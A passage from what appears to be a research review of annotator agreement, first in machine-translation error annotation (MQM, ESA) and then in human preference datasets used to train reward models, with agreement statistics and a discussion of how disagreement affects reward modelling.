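*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) compared the errors that three to five professional translators marked in the same 150 sentences in each of four language pairs. Kappa between two annotators, calculated word by word, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30. The number of errors marked also varied widely. In the Spanish–English sentences, one annotator marked 98 and another 255. WMT's judges had reached kappas between 0.25 and 0.49 in the preceding three years, but they were judging whole sentences, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

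One Spanish translation in the study said that a student *había sido a Eton* instead of *había ido a Eton*. Two annotators found the mistake, but one marked *sido* and the other *había sido*, apparently because one saw a wrong word and the other a wrong verb phrase. Spans also differ when annotators have different corrections in mind. Word order is the clearest case, because an annotator can often repair a sentence by moving either of two phrases. In German–English comparisons, annotators disagreed 8.9% of the time about whether a sentence had a word-order error, but 24.2% of the time about the location of such errors.

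Annotators had trouble choosing categories because some errors can reasonably be described in several ways. The same Spanish sentence used *Es* ("is") for "You're," which could be a mistranslation, an omission of the formal pronoun *usted*, or a failure to agree with an implied *tú*. Two of the three annotators did not mark it at all. Lommel and colleagues wrote a decision tree for later projects because they found that translators often knew how to fix a sentence but lacked the linguistic training to classify the error. They still expected some disagreement, since people differ in dialect, education and taste.

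Better instructions help with some kinds of error more than others. In *Agree to Disagree*, Popović (2021) examined English product and film reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian, and used the F1 formula to measure the overlap between the words two annotators marked. When annotators looked for changes in meaning, overlap was 84% for mistranslated words but 35% for omissions. Popović thought more precise instructions could easily improve agreement on omissions, but that disagreement over errors that spread across a whole phrase, such as a mishandled negation, is partly inherent in the task. About a quarter of the marked words had no identifiable linguistic fault. Annotators had extended a mark to correct neighboring words or objected to the style, and overlap on these words was 20%.

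Agreement also tends to fall as translations improve. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) had two annotators mark errors in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. Kappa was 0.51 for whether a sentence contained a given type of error and 0.64 for whether it contained any error. These figures are higher than those from 2014 partly because agreement was measured by sentence, so the annotators could agree without marking the same span. They also had nearly identical training and sometimes discussed difficult sentences. Kappa for the presence of any error fell from 0.80 for the worst system to 0.51 for the best, which used a neural network. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the errors remaining in fluent output are harder to notice and more open to debate.

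### Strict and lenient raters

Annotators who find the same errors may still differ in how harshly they penalize them. In the 2020 data of Freitag and colleagues, the six raters' average penalties were within about 20% of the overall mean for English to German and about 30% for Chinese to English. The strictest English-to-German rater averaged 2.45 points per segment and the most lenient 1.69. This difference of 0.76 is most of the gap between the best machine system (2.02) and the worst (2.99). Raters also differed in which categories they used. One gave fewer accuracy penalties than most but used the "awkward" category heavily, while another hardly used it. Each rater judged a different mix of documents, so some of the variation may reflect the texts.

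The published version of that study also reports two figures, averaged over pairs of raters, that people often cite as the agreement rate for MQM: 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. The corresponding figures for the professionals' plain scores were lower, at 0.304 and 0.169. But the researchers sorted MQM penalties into seven bins before calculating agreement. One bin held scores of exactly 0 and the next held scores above 0 and up to 5, so penalties of 0.1 and 5 counted as agreement, while 5 and 6 did not.

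Popović and Belz (2022), in *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, point out that the study does not specify how it calculated agreement between the bins. The figures are probably corrected for chance, since one pair of raters using plain scores had an agreement of 0.008, far below the raw rate that guessing on a seven-point scale would produce. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) recalculated agreement on the English–German marks and got a kappa of 0.208 for segments and an alpha of 0.456 for spans. The 0.584 is therefore a poor basis for comparing MQM with other annotation, such as that of InstructGPT's labelers, whose agreement was 0.46.

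Popović and Belz show how much agreement scores depend on the measure, using one set of marks by four annotators. Alpha was 0.705 for the number of words marked in each sentence and 0.567 for the percentage of words marked. The percentages differed partly because annotators inserted a tag for each omission, which made the sentence longer. Equal counts can also hide disagreement about which words are wrong. In one sentence, three annotators each marked two words, but one of them chose a different two.

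### Agreement across 70 language pairs

Most of these studies covered only a few language pairs. In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement on three datasets:

- MQM marks on WMT's 2023 translations, in two language pairs, with three independent annotations of each segment.
- MQM marks on translated web pages, in 70 language pairs, with two independent annotations of each segment.
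- ESA marks and scores on WMT's 2025 translations, in 14 language pairs and five kinds of text.

The segments were mostly long, often around 140 words, so annotators had more chances to differ than they would on single sentences. Agreement on scores was well below an alpha of 0.667 for both language pairs in the 2023 data, and below that level for nearly all of the 70 pairs in the web data. The exceptions were translations into English from Russian, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Pairs without English had the lowest agreement as a group. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement was close to zero or negative. On these two pairs, annotations by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one round of human annotation than with the other, which suggests that one round was faulty.

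Alpha for ESA scores was also mostly below 0.667. The clear exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where it exceeded 0.90 in every kind of text. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators were instructed to give any translation in the wrong variety a 0. They could apply this simple rule reliably, but their agreement is weak evidence of how well they would judge finer differences in Egyptian Arabic.

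The next table gives the F1 between human annotators for the marks themselves.

| What has to match | WMT 2023, MQM | Web pages, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans overlap by at least one character | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Individual characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans, both major | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping spans, both minor | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Both find no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

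Even when two marks counted as a match if they shared a single character, only about half the marks in the 2023 data matched one from another annotator. Agreement on category was lower still, with an F1 of 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.36 for omission, 0.18 for grammar, 0.04 for the format of names and 0.00 for register. A few rare categories did better, including character encoding at 0.28, presumably because garbled characters are easy to spot.

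Annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones in both WMT datasets. For web pages they agreed more on minor errors, perhaps because major errors were rarer there, and F1 tends to be lower for rare marks. The figures for error-free segments are low because someone can nearly always find a phrase to quibble with in several paragraphs of good translation.

Disagreement over minor errors matters more as systems improve, because better output has fewer major errors to separate one system from another. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, minor errors contributed 44% of the penalty for the worst machine system, 56% for the best machine system and 72% for the best human translation. The score of a good translation therefore depends more on the errors that annotators mark least consistently. The same should happen in preference data as a policy improves and the two responses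 in a pair come to differ only in small ways.

Almaghout and colleagues also tested four language models. On the 2023 data, the models usually agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another, especially about minor errors. The models also gave high scores to the translations in the wrong variety of Arabic, despite instructions to score them 0. For 20 of the 32 web-page pairs without English, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans significantly more than the humans agreed among themselves, but agreement among the humans was low. Almaghout and colleagues also question whether 0.667 is a realistic standard for such a subjective task.

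### Keeping strictness out of the comparison

Some remedies leave the marks unchanged but reduce the effect of differences in strictness between annotators. Suppose a strict annotator always gives twice the penalty that a lenient one would, and the lenient one would give translation A 2 penalty points and translation B 3. If the strict annotator judges A and the lenient one judges B, A receives 4 points and B receives 3, so the worse translation wins. If the same annotator judges both, A wins whether that annotator is strict or lenient.

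In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of nearly 140,000 segment ratings of WMT's 2022 translations. They then checked how often a repeat evaluation preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. For English to German, this was roughly twice as likely when the same rater judged all translations of a document as when translations were assigned to raters freely. In a holistic pairwise comparison, one person already judges both responses, but a developer who builds preferences from error marks has to assign both responses to the same rater deliberately.

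Another option is to normalize the scores by rater:

normalized score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

In the simulations, normalizing helped considerably when different raters had judged competing translations. The gain was often small when one rater had judged them all, and Riley and colleagues recommend normalizing only weakly. It also depends on raters having seen texts of similar quality. A rater who was given worse translations would look strict, and normalizing would remove a real difference in quality.

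### A second look at the marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed completed MQM annotations of news from WMT 2023 and could delete, change or add marks. The earlier marks came from the reviewer, another translator or a machine, and the reviewer did not know which.

Annotators who reviewed their own work kept more than 80% of their marks unchanged. They also marked new errors, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-to-English translation and 41% for English-to-German. Annotators who reviewed a colleague's work deleted between a fifth and a quarter of the marks and added new ones equal to more than half the original number. Much of the disagreement after one pass therefore seems to come from missed errors.

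To test whether the second pass increased agreement, the researchers compared groups with no members in common. Each comparison was between a translator who had revised their own marks and another who had revised a third person's. The table shows the range across the comparisons, including how often the marks implied the same verdict on two translations (first better, second better or equal).

| Measure | Language pair | After one pass | After two passes |
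|---|---|---|---|
| Character F1 | Chinese to English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Character F1 | English to German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Same verdict on a pair | Chinese to English | 53–54% | 57% |
| Same verdict on a pair | English to German | 57–58% | 65–66% |

Of these measures, the verdicts are closest to the labels a reward model needs. When two experts each made one pass, their marks led to the same verdict only a little more than half the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed evenly among the three options. A second pass improved agreement but required more expert work.

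Reviewers might also agree more because they accept whatever errors are already marked. Riley and colleagues tested this by planting false errors in one document per language pair. They marked one or two random words as a major error, only where none of the three original annotators had marked anything. Reviewers deleted 82% of the false errors in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German. They left 13% and 25% untouched, although the researchers had expected almost none. A few reviewers account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14%, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. Planted errors could help a project identify such reviewers before using their labels.

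### Starting from machine marks

A machine can provide the first pass more cheaply. In the same experiment, translators kept just under half of the machine's marks unchanged and added roughly two new ones for every mark it had made. For English to German, their verdicts on pairs matched a colleague's self-revised marks 63% of the time, compared with 60% when they started from scratch. For Chinese to English, the rate stayed at 53%. Starting from machine marks took 2% less time than starting from scratch for German and 12% less for Chinese.

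The effect on agreement was much larger in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), which added machine marks to ESA. A program based on GPT-4 highlighted possible errors in English–German translations and tended to mark too many rather than too few. Professional translators corrected the highlights and then chose an overall score. The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which ignores differences in strictness.

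| Scores compared | Ordinary ESA | ESA with machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, overall scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two annotators, scores calculated from marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same annotator two months later, overall scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same annotator two months later, scores calculated from marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

Part of the increase in agreement is automatic, because two annotators who start from the same machine marks and leave most of them alone will end up with similar marks, whether or not the machine was right. Agreement on the overall scores is better evidence because annotators chose the scores themselves, but they had all seen the same highlights first. Annotators given machine marks finished with 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without them, and their average score was 76.7 rather than 81.8.

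To test whether annotators trusted the machine's highlights blindly, the researchers garbled some translations and left the garbled words unhighlighted. In one, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Annotators who were shown machine highlights marked the garbled words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for annotators without them. But they scored the garbled version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the annotators without highlights. After seeing a garbled example, they accepted 73% of the machine's suggestions instead of 84%. They don't seem to have followed the machine blindly, though the results don't show that their scores became more accurate.

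Machine marks can also favor particular outputs. The assisted evaluation ranked GPT-4's own translations first, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method may be biased toward systems built on the model that supplies the marks. A developer who used a model to pre-mark responses from a related policy would run the same risk. Higher agreement among the annotators would not show whether the marks were biased.

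### Single items and averages

Annotators who disagree about individual segments can still agree about which system is better. Zouhar and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a score:

score of system m on segment i = a(m) − d(i) + e(m, i)

Here a(m) is the system's quality, d(i) is the segment's difficulty and e(m, i) is the annotator's error. If every system translates the same segments, difficulty lowers all their averages equally and cancels out of the comparison. If the annotators' errors favor no system, their effect on the comparison shrinks toward zero as the number of segments grows.

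Suppose one system is truly better by 0.3 points, and the annotator's errors on each segment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The better system gets the better score on a single segment only about 52% of the time. Its average score is better 70% of the time over 100 segments and 95% of the time over 1,000.

In the 2022 data of Riley and colleagues, two raters ordered the systems more similarly over all the documents they shared than on a single document. The average rank correlation between their orderings rose from 0.40 to 0.69 for English to German, and from 0.29 to 0.85 for English to Chinese. The English-to-Chinese raters agreed less than the English-to-German raters on single documents but more overall, so agreement on items is an unreliable guide to agreement on systems. Similarly, one of the two Croatian annotators marked 771 errors in total and the other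 595, yet both put the three systems in the same order.

Averaging does not remove biases that raters share, such as a preference for literal translations.

A reward model falls between the two cases. It learns from labels on single items and has to score single items, but training fits one set of parameters to the whole dataset, which works like averaging over items that have something in common. If thousands of pairs contain a wrong number, annotators' random mistakes on those pairs largely cancel, and the reward model can learn that wrong numbers are bad even if many individual labels are unreliable. Averaging helps much less with faults that appear in only a few pairs, and annotators often agree least on those faults. None of these translation studies trained a reward model, so this is an inference from how averaging works, but it fits the results of Shen and colleagues' label-flipping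 experiment.

In simulations by Riley and colleagues, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, because differences between documents added more noise than differences between raters. This suggests spending an annotation budget for training data on more pairs before second opinions, although the raters in that study were experts and less experienced annotators may be noisier.

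Test data is different because each label serves as the correct answer for one item. If 20% of the labels in a two-way test set are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear 80% accurate, and a model that has learned the annotators' habits may score higher. Extra annotation passes are therefore easier to justify for test data. The 2025 study by Riley and colleagues recommends re-annotation for a similar purpose, building test sets for checking automatic metrics.

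## How well do annotators agree when they choose the better response?

In several well-known preference datasets, two annotators disagree about which response is better between 23% and 38% of the time. They disagree this often even though they don't have to highlight spans or assign categories, which would give them more ways to disagree.

### Agreement figures from preference datasets

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts after training that showed them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. When neither was indifferent, two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.44 if both answers are equally likely. More training might not have raised agreement much, because the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the subset where they had labeled the most pairs.

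Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time (kappa 0.60) when one summary came from a model and the other from a person, but about 65% of the time (kappa 0.30) when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. When the researchers discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%.

The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* ranked four to nine responses at a time, and their instructions encouraged ties. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, as mentioned earlier, while labelers OpenAI hired without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may not have caused the difference, since the unscreened group produced no training data and may have judged different responses. Ignoring ties, the unscreened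 group's kappa is about 0.55. Counting a tie as a third answer would lower the agreement expected by chance and so raise kappa for both groups.

Agreement was lower in Anthropic's dataset, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn, mostly using their own idea of "helpful." Anthropic selected workers for their writing ability and did not screen them for agreement. On about 320 pairs, its researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, a kappa of 0.26. The dataset has no ties, and Anthropic had already dropped every pair on which the crowdworker reported the weakest preference, so agreement was low even without the closest pairs. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward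 model was also less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The largest reward model learned to predict the crowdworkers' choices, but its predictions matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. This fits the argument that training averages out individual annotators' mistakes.

Some disagreement comes from asking for one verdict on several qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. If each question has two equally likely answers, kappa is 0.23 for overall preference, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Separating the questions is a small step toward itemizing. The developer, rather than the annotators, then has to weigh helpfulness against safety before a policy can learn from a single score.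 MQM's designers made the same kind of trade-off when they fixed the weights.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the scores as a preference. They also restored pairs that HelpSteer2's creators had dropped for high disagreement.

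| Dataset | Who was compared | Ties | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Two labelers | Left out | 72% | 0.44 |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Labeler and researcher | Left out | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two screened labelers | Allowed | 72.6% | About 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two unscreened labelers | Allowed | 77.3% | About 0.55 |
| Anthropic (2022) | Crowdworker and researcher | None | About 63% | 0.26 |
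| MultiPref (2024) | Two annotators | Allowed | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Two annotators | Equal scores | – | 0.39 (weighted) |

The weighted kappas give partial credit for near misses, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

Error marks do not clearly produce higher or lower agreement than holistic judgments. In the 2025 study by Riley and colleagues, two translators' error marks after one pass gave the same three-way verdict 53 to 58% of the time. If the three verdicts are equally likely, that is a kappa of about 0.30 to 0.37, within the range in the table. However, the studies differ in their texts, annotators and treatment of ties.

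### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes.

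| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
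| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and other faults | 14% | 24% |

The shares in each column add up to about 160% because many disagreements had more than one cause. Length is the most common cause. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to discuss the factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's taste. Two careful annotators can disagree if one wants guidance and the other wants a quick answer.

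Errors were a factor in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements. Annotators may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters, as they do in translation. But most of the other causes would remain even if every annotator noticed every error.

The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, so these shares depend on their interpretation. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. They agreed more about the causes of disagreement than the annotators had about which response was better. The causes also vary with the prompts. In the HelpSteer2 sample, for example, no disagreement was about safety.

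### How a reward model handles a split vote

In principle, a Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split among annotators by giving both responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by training one reward model on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to whichever response it preferred, on pairs it had not seen in training.

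| How annotators voted | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators diverged, with strong preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

The reward models were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on, and slightly more confident when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Majority labels make this likely, because a 3–1 vote produces the same label as a 4–0 vote. Training on every vote made the model less confident overall, but it still did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, its confidence was only slightly higher on agreed pairs (0.718) than on divided pairs (0.678).

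A single score per response also hides disagreement. Equal scores could mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that half the users strongly want one and half strongly want the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which can be wider when people disagree about it. These models were better at detecting pairs that people disagreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

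If the reward model cannot detect when annotators disagree, training can push a policy toward the majority's taste in length as hard as toward a correction that everyone wants. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in evaluations that use a language model as the judge. The judge consistently picked a winner on pairs that divided annotators, and so penalized models that asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt or refused a request that people disagreed about.

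### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Differences in taste should be fairly stable, so one way to test for them is to ask the same person again. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, an annotator rated the same polite reply to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A stable preference could hardly explain all three ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these cases the annotator had no real opinion, and that in 14 the annotator had formed one on the spot, weighing different considerations each time. Another four looked like careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected these cases because the ratings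 were inconsistent, so the counts do not show how common such answers are overall.

Their finding that inconsistent annotators rate content as less harmful comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, where annotators did not rate identical prompts twice. The researchers therefore had to measure consistency indirectly. Three language models assigned prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they then calculated

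inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same size

The random groups came from the same annotator's ratings, which corrects for some people using more of the scale than others. A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, with 50 points as the threshold for a harmful verdict. Panels from the more consistent half reached the opposite majority verdict from whole-group panels on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. These counts are from the paper's appendix, while the 18.6% mentioned earlier is from its main text.

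The ratio can make careful judgment look like inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from mild to severe. An annotator who rates all of them 90 has no variance and appears perfectly consistent. One who rates them 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity appears inconsistent, despite making finer distinctions. The first annotator also has the higher average, so this flaw could explain part of the link between consistency and stricter ratings. Filtering by the ratio might remove some of the most attentive annotators.

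A more direct test compared annotators' ratings of three pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Inconsistency varied gradually across the whole group, and annotators' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so removing a few bad annotators would not fix the problem.

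### Noise or a real difference?

More votes help find the right answer when disagreement is noise, but they only measure the majority more precisely when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A single vote favors the short answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine favors it 73% of the time, and a very large panel would favor it almost always, even though 40% of users still prefer the long one.

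Some disagreements between annotators appear to be mistakes or noise, and others appear to be real differences in preference. After researchers discussed their disagreements about summaries, they agreed 95% of the time, which suggests that they had mostly overlooked or misunderstood something, though they may also have persuaded one another. The ratings of "Hello" look like pure noise, while the disagreement over the necklace question looks like a real difference in preference. Preference datasets usually can't distinguish noise from real differences because they rarely ask the same person twice.

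Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset creators should choose in advance between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, and disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Data collected without making this choice neither properly represents the range of opinion nor consistently reflects one view.

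To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement much more than a short definition did. (The raw agreement of 73.9% is close to that of InstructGPT's labelers, but kappa is less than half as high because the labels were lopsided, which put chance agreement at about 67%.) The guidelines changed the question from "Is this hateful?" to "Does this meet our criteria?" without changing what people personally found hateful. High agreement in the group given detailed guidelines therefore shows that people could apply the criteria, not that the criteria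 were right.

By this standard, Anthropic's data is close to descriptive, because crowdworkers used their own idea of helpfulness, but it records only one choice per comparison, so it can't be used to determine how opinions were distributed. OpenAI was more prescriptive. It told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could therefore choose different responses to the same prompt.

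### Guidance for each pair

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used guidance written for each pair of responses instead of a general set of instructions. Language models described the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two responses. Human annotators checked this material and made the final decision, using search engines and other language models for help. The researchers then relabeled these pairs by several methods and compared the results with the original human labels.

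| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Every method did worse on subjective pairs. These figures measure how well each method reproduces one set of labels, not how well independent annotators agree. Annotators made the original labels with help from language models, which gives methods that use such models an advantage. The project also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, and annotators discarded any they could not decide. Agreement would probably have been lower if the sample had included the discarded pairs.

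Liu and colleagues also tested the effect on reward models, starting from one with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding pairs judged without guidance raised the score by 0.4 points, pairs judged with guidance raised it by 1.1, and pairs judged under the full protocol, which gave people search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Each method used a different subset of the data, and the subsets had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart before the test. The 0.7-point benefit of guidance alone is barely larger than that difference. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are more convincing, and suggest that helping people check facts improved the scores more than telling them what to value.

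The researchers acknowledge that their approach gains consistency at the cost of flexibility, and may fail to capture minority preferences.

### What a fixed error taxonomy leaves out

An error taxonomy is a strongly prescriptive form of annotation. Its designers decide which faults count, and its weights determine how much each fault counts. MQM, for example, puts matters of personal taste at a neutral level with a weight of 0.

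If disagreement is mostly noise, an error taxonomy should help. Annotators no longer have to invent their own standard of quality, and the developer can use disagreements over category or severity to see which instructions to improve. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that even prescriptive projects usually don't record which guideline an annotator applied to each item, and proposes doing so. Error marks already include much of this information, because every mark has a category.

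Yet translators who use MQM agree much less than Röttger and colleagues' annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.78. Those annotators answered one yes-or-no question about a short post, whereas a translator has to search a text for every possible error. The re-annotation experiments indicate that many disagreements arise because one person overlooked an error. Guidelines that settle what counts as an error cannot ensure that annotators notice it.

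A taxonomy hides real differences in what people want. Both answers to the necklace question could be free of errors, in which case they would tie with a penalty of 0. The developer could add a category for excessive length, but then annotators who like detail would have to penalize the long answer too. Similarly, a rule can make annotators agree about which requests a model should refuse, but users who disagree with the rule will still be dissatisfied. A developer may want this uniformity for safety, where consistent behavior can matter more than matching individual tastes, but it is harder to justify for length or format.

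A taxonomy makes the developer's decision visible, because anyone can read the categories and weights and object to them. But if annotators could not record on the form that they liked the longer answer, recomputing the preferences with new weights cannot show how many did. The dataset can show this only if annotators were free to choose and each person's vote was kept.

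## What happens when the same outputs are judged both ways?

Agreement figures from separate studies can differ for reasons unrelated to the method of judging, such as how the researchers treat ties. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. They pick the same winner in 50 pairs and opposite winners in 20, and in the other 30 one of them calls a tie. If a tie counts as a third answer, they agree 50% of the time and kappa is about 0.19. If the researchers drop every pair with a tie, the same judgments give 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.43.

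The number of possible answers also affects how often annotators agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), panels of five experts judged Chinese paintings both by comparing pairs and by rating each painting from 1 to 5. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of the pairs but the same rating for only 5.7% of the paintings. Because comparisons had three possible answers and ratings had five, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs, with the higher-rated painting as the winner. The experts were then unanimous on 28.7% of the pairs, so nearly two-thirds of the original gap came from the answer scale.

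Different annotators can also produce very different results with the same method. Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM annotators, who marked 0.53 errors per segment in translations where WMT's own MQM annotators had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues call this gap sevenfold, though these averages put it closer to six. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scoring with pairwise choice, reports 55.3% agreement for the choices but warns against comparing this with its rubric figure, because only the rubric scorers judged overlapping outputs. A fair comparison of the methods needs the same outputs and, ideally, the same annotators.

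### Three ways of judging the same translations

Song and colleagues came close to judging the same outputs both ways, using news translations from WMT 2023. They used 377 Chinese-to-English segments, averaging 32 English words, and 104 English-to-German segments, averaging 72. For each language pair, they picked five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not reliably tell apart, to make the task hard. Eight translators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German, and the same three judged a given segment under all three methods. For the two MQM methods, the researchers compared the penalties of the two translations, so every method produced one of the same three labels (first better, second better or tie).

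The alphas fill three cells of the table from the start of this report:

| | One translation at a time | Two side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Holistic** | Not tested | 0.238 Chinese–English, 0.240 English–German |
| **Itemized** | 0.218 Chinese–English, 0.235 English–German | 0.251 Chinese–English, 0.359 English–German |

Adding a second translation to MQM raised alpha by 0.03 for Chinese–English and 0.12 for English–German. Dropping the error marks then lowered it by 0.01 and 0.12. A study that compared only ordinary MQM with side-by-side choice would have made both changes at once and found almost no difference, because the alphas for those two methods are within 0.02 of each other.

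Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas an annotator who only chooses between outputs has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. If so, choices should become less consistent as the text gets longer. They divided the segments into thirds by length, and the results for the shortest and longest thirds partly support this prediction.

| Segments | Average length | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
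|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, shortest | 13 words | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Chinese–English, longest | 53 words | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| English–German, shortest | 11 words | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
| English–German, longest | 129 words | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

Both side-by-side methods clearly beat ordinary MQM on the shortest segments. The advantage mostly disappeared on the longest segments, where the choices for English–German agreed less than the MQM scores did. Results for the middle third did not always fall in between, so length does not fully explain the difference. Many chatbot responses are longer than 129 words, so the gains on short segments may not carry over to them.

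### Why a second translation helps

If two systems make the same mistake in the same words, an annotator should treat it the same way in both translations. An annotator who marks a shared major error in translation A but overlooks it in B gives B an unwarranted five-point lead, which can decide the comparison. Song and colleagues aligned the words of each pair of translations and counted how often annotators who marked an error in shared wording marked the same span in both.

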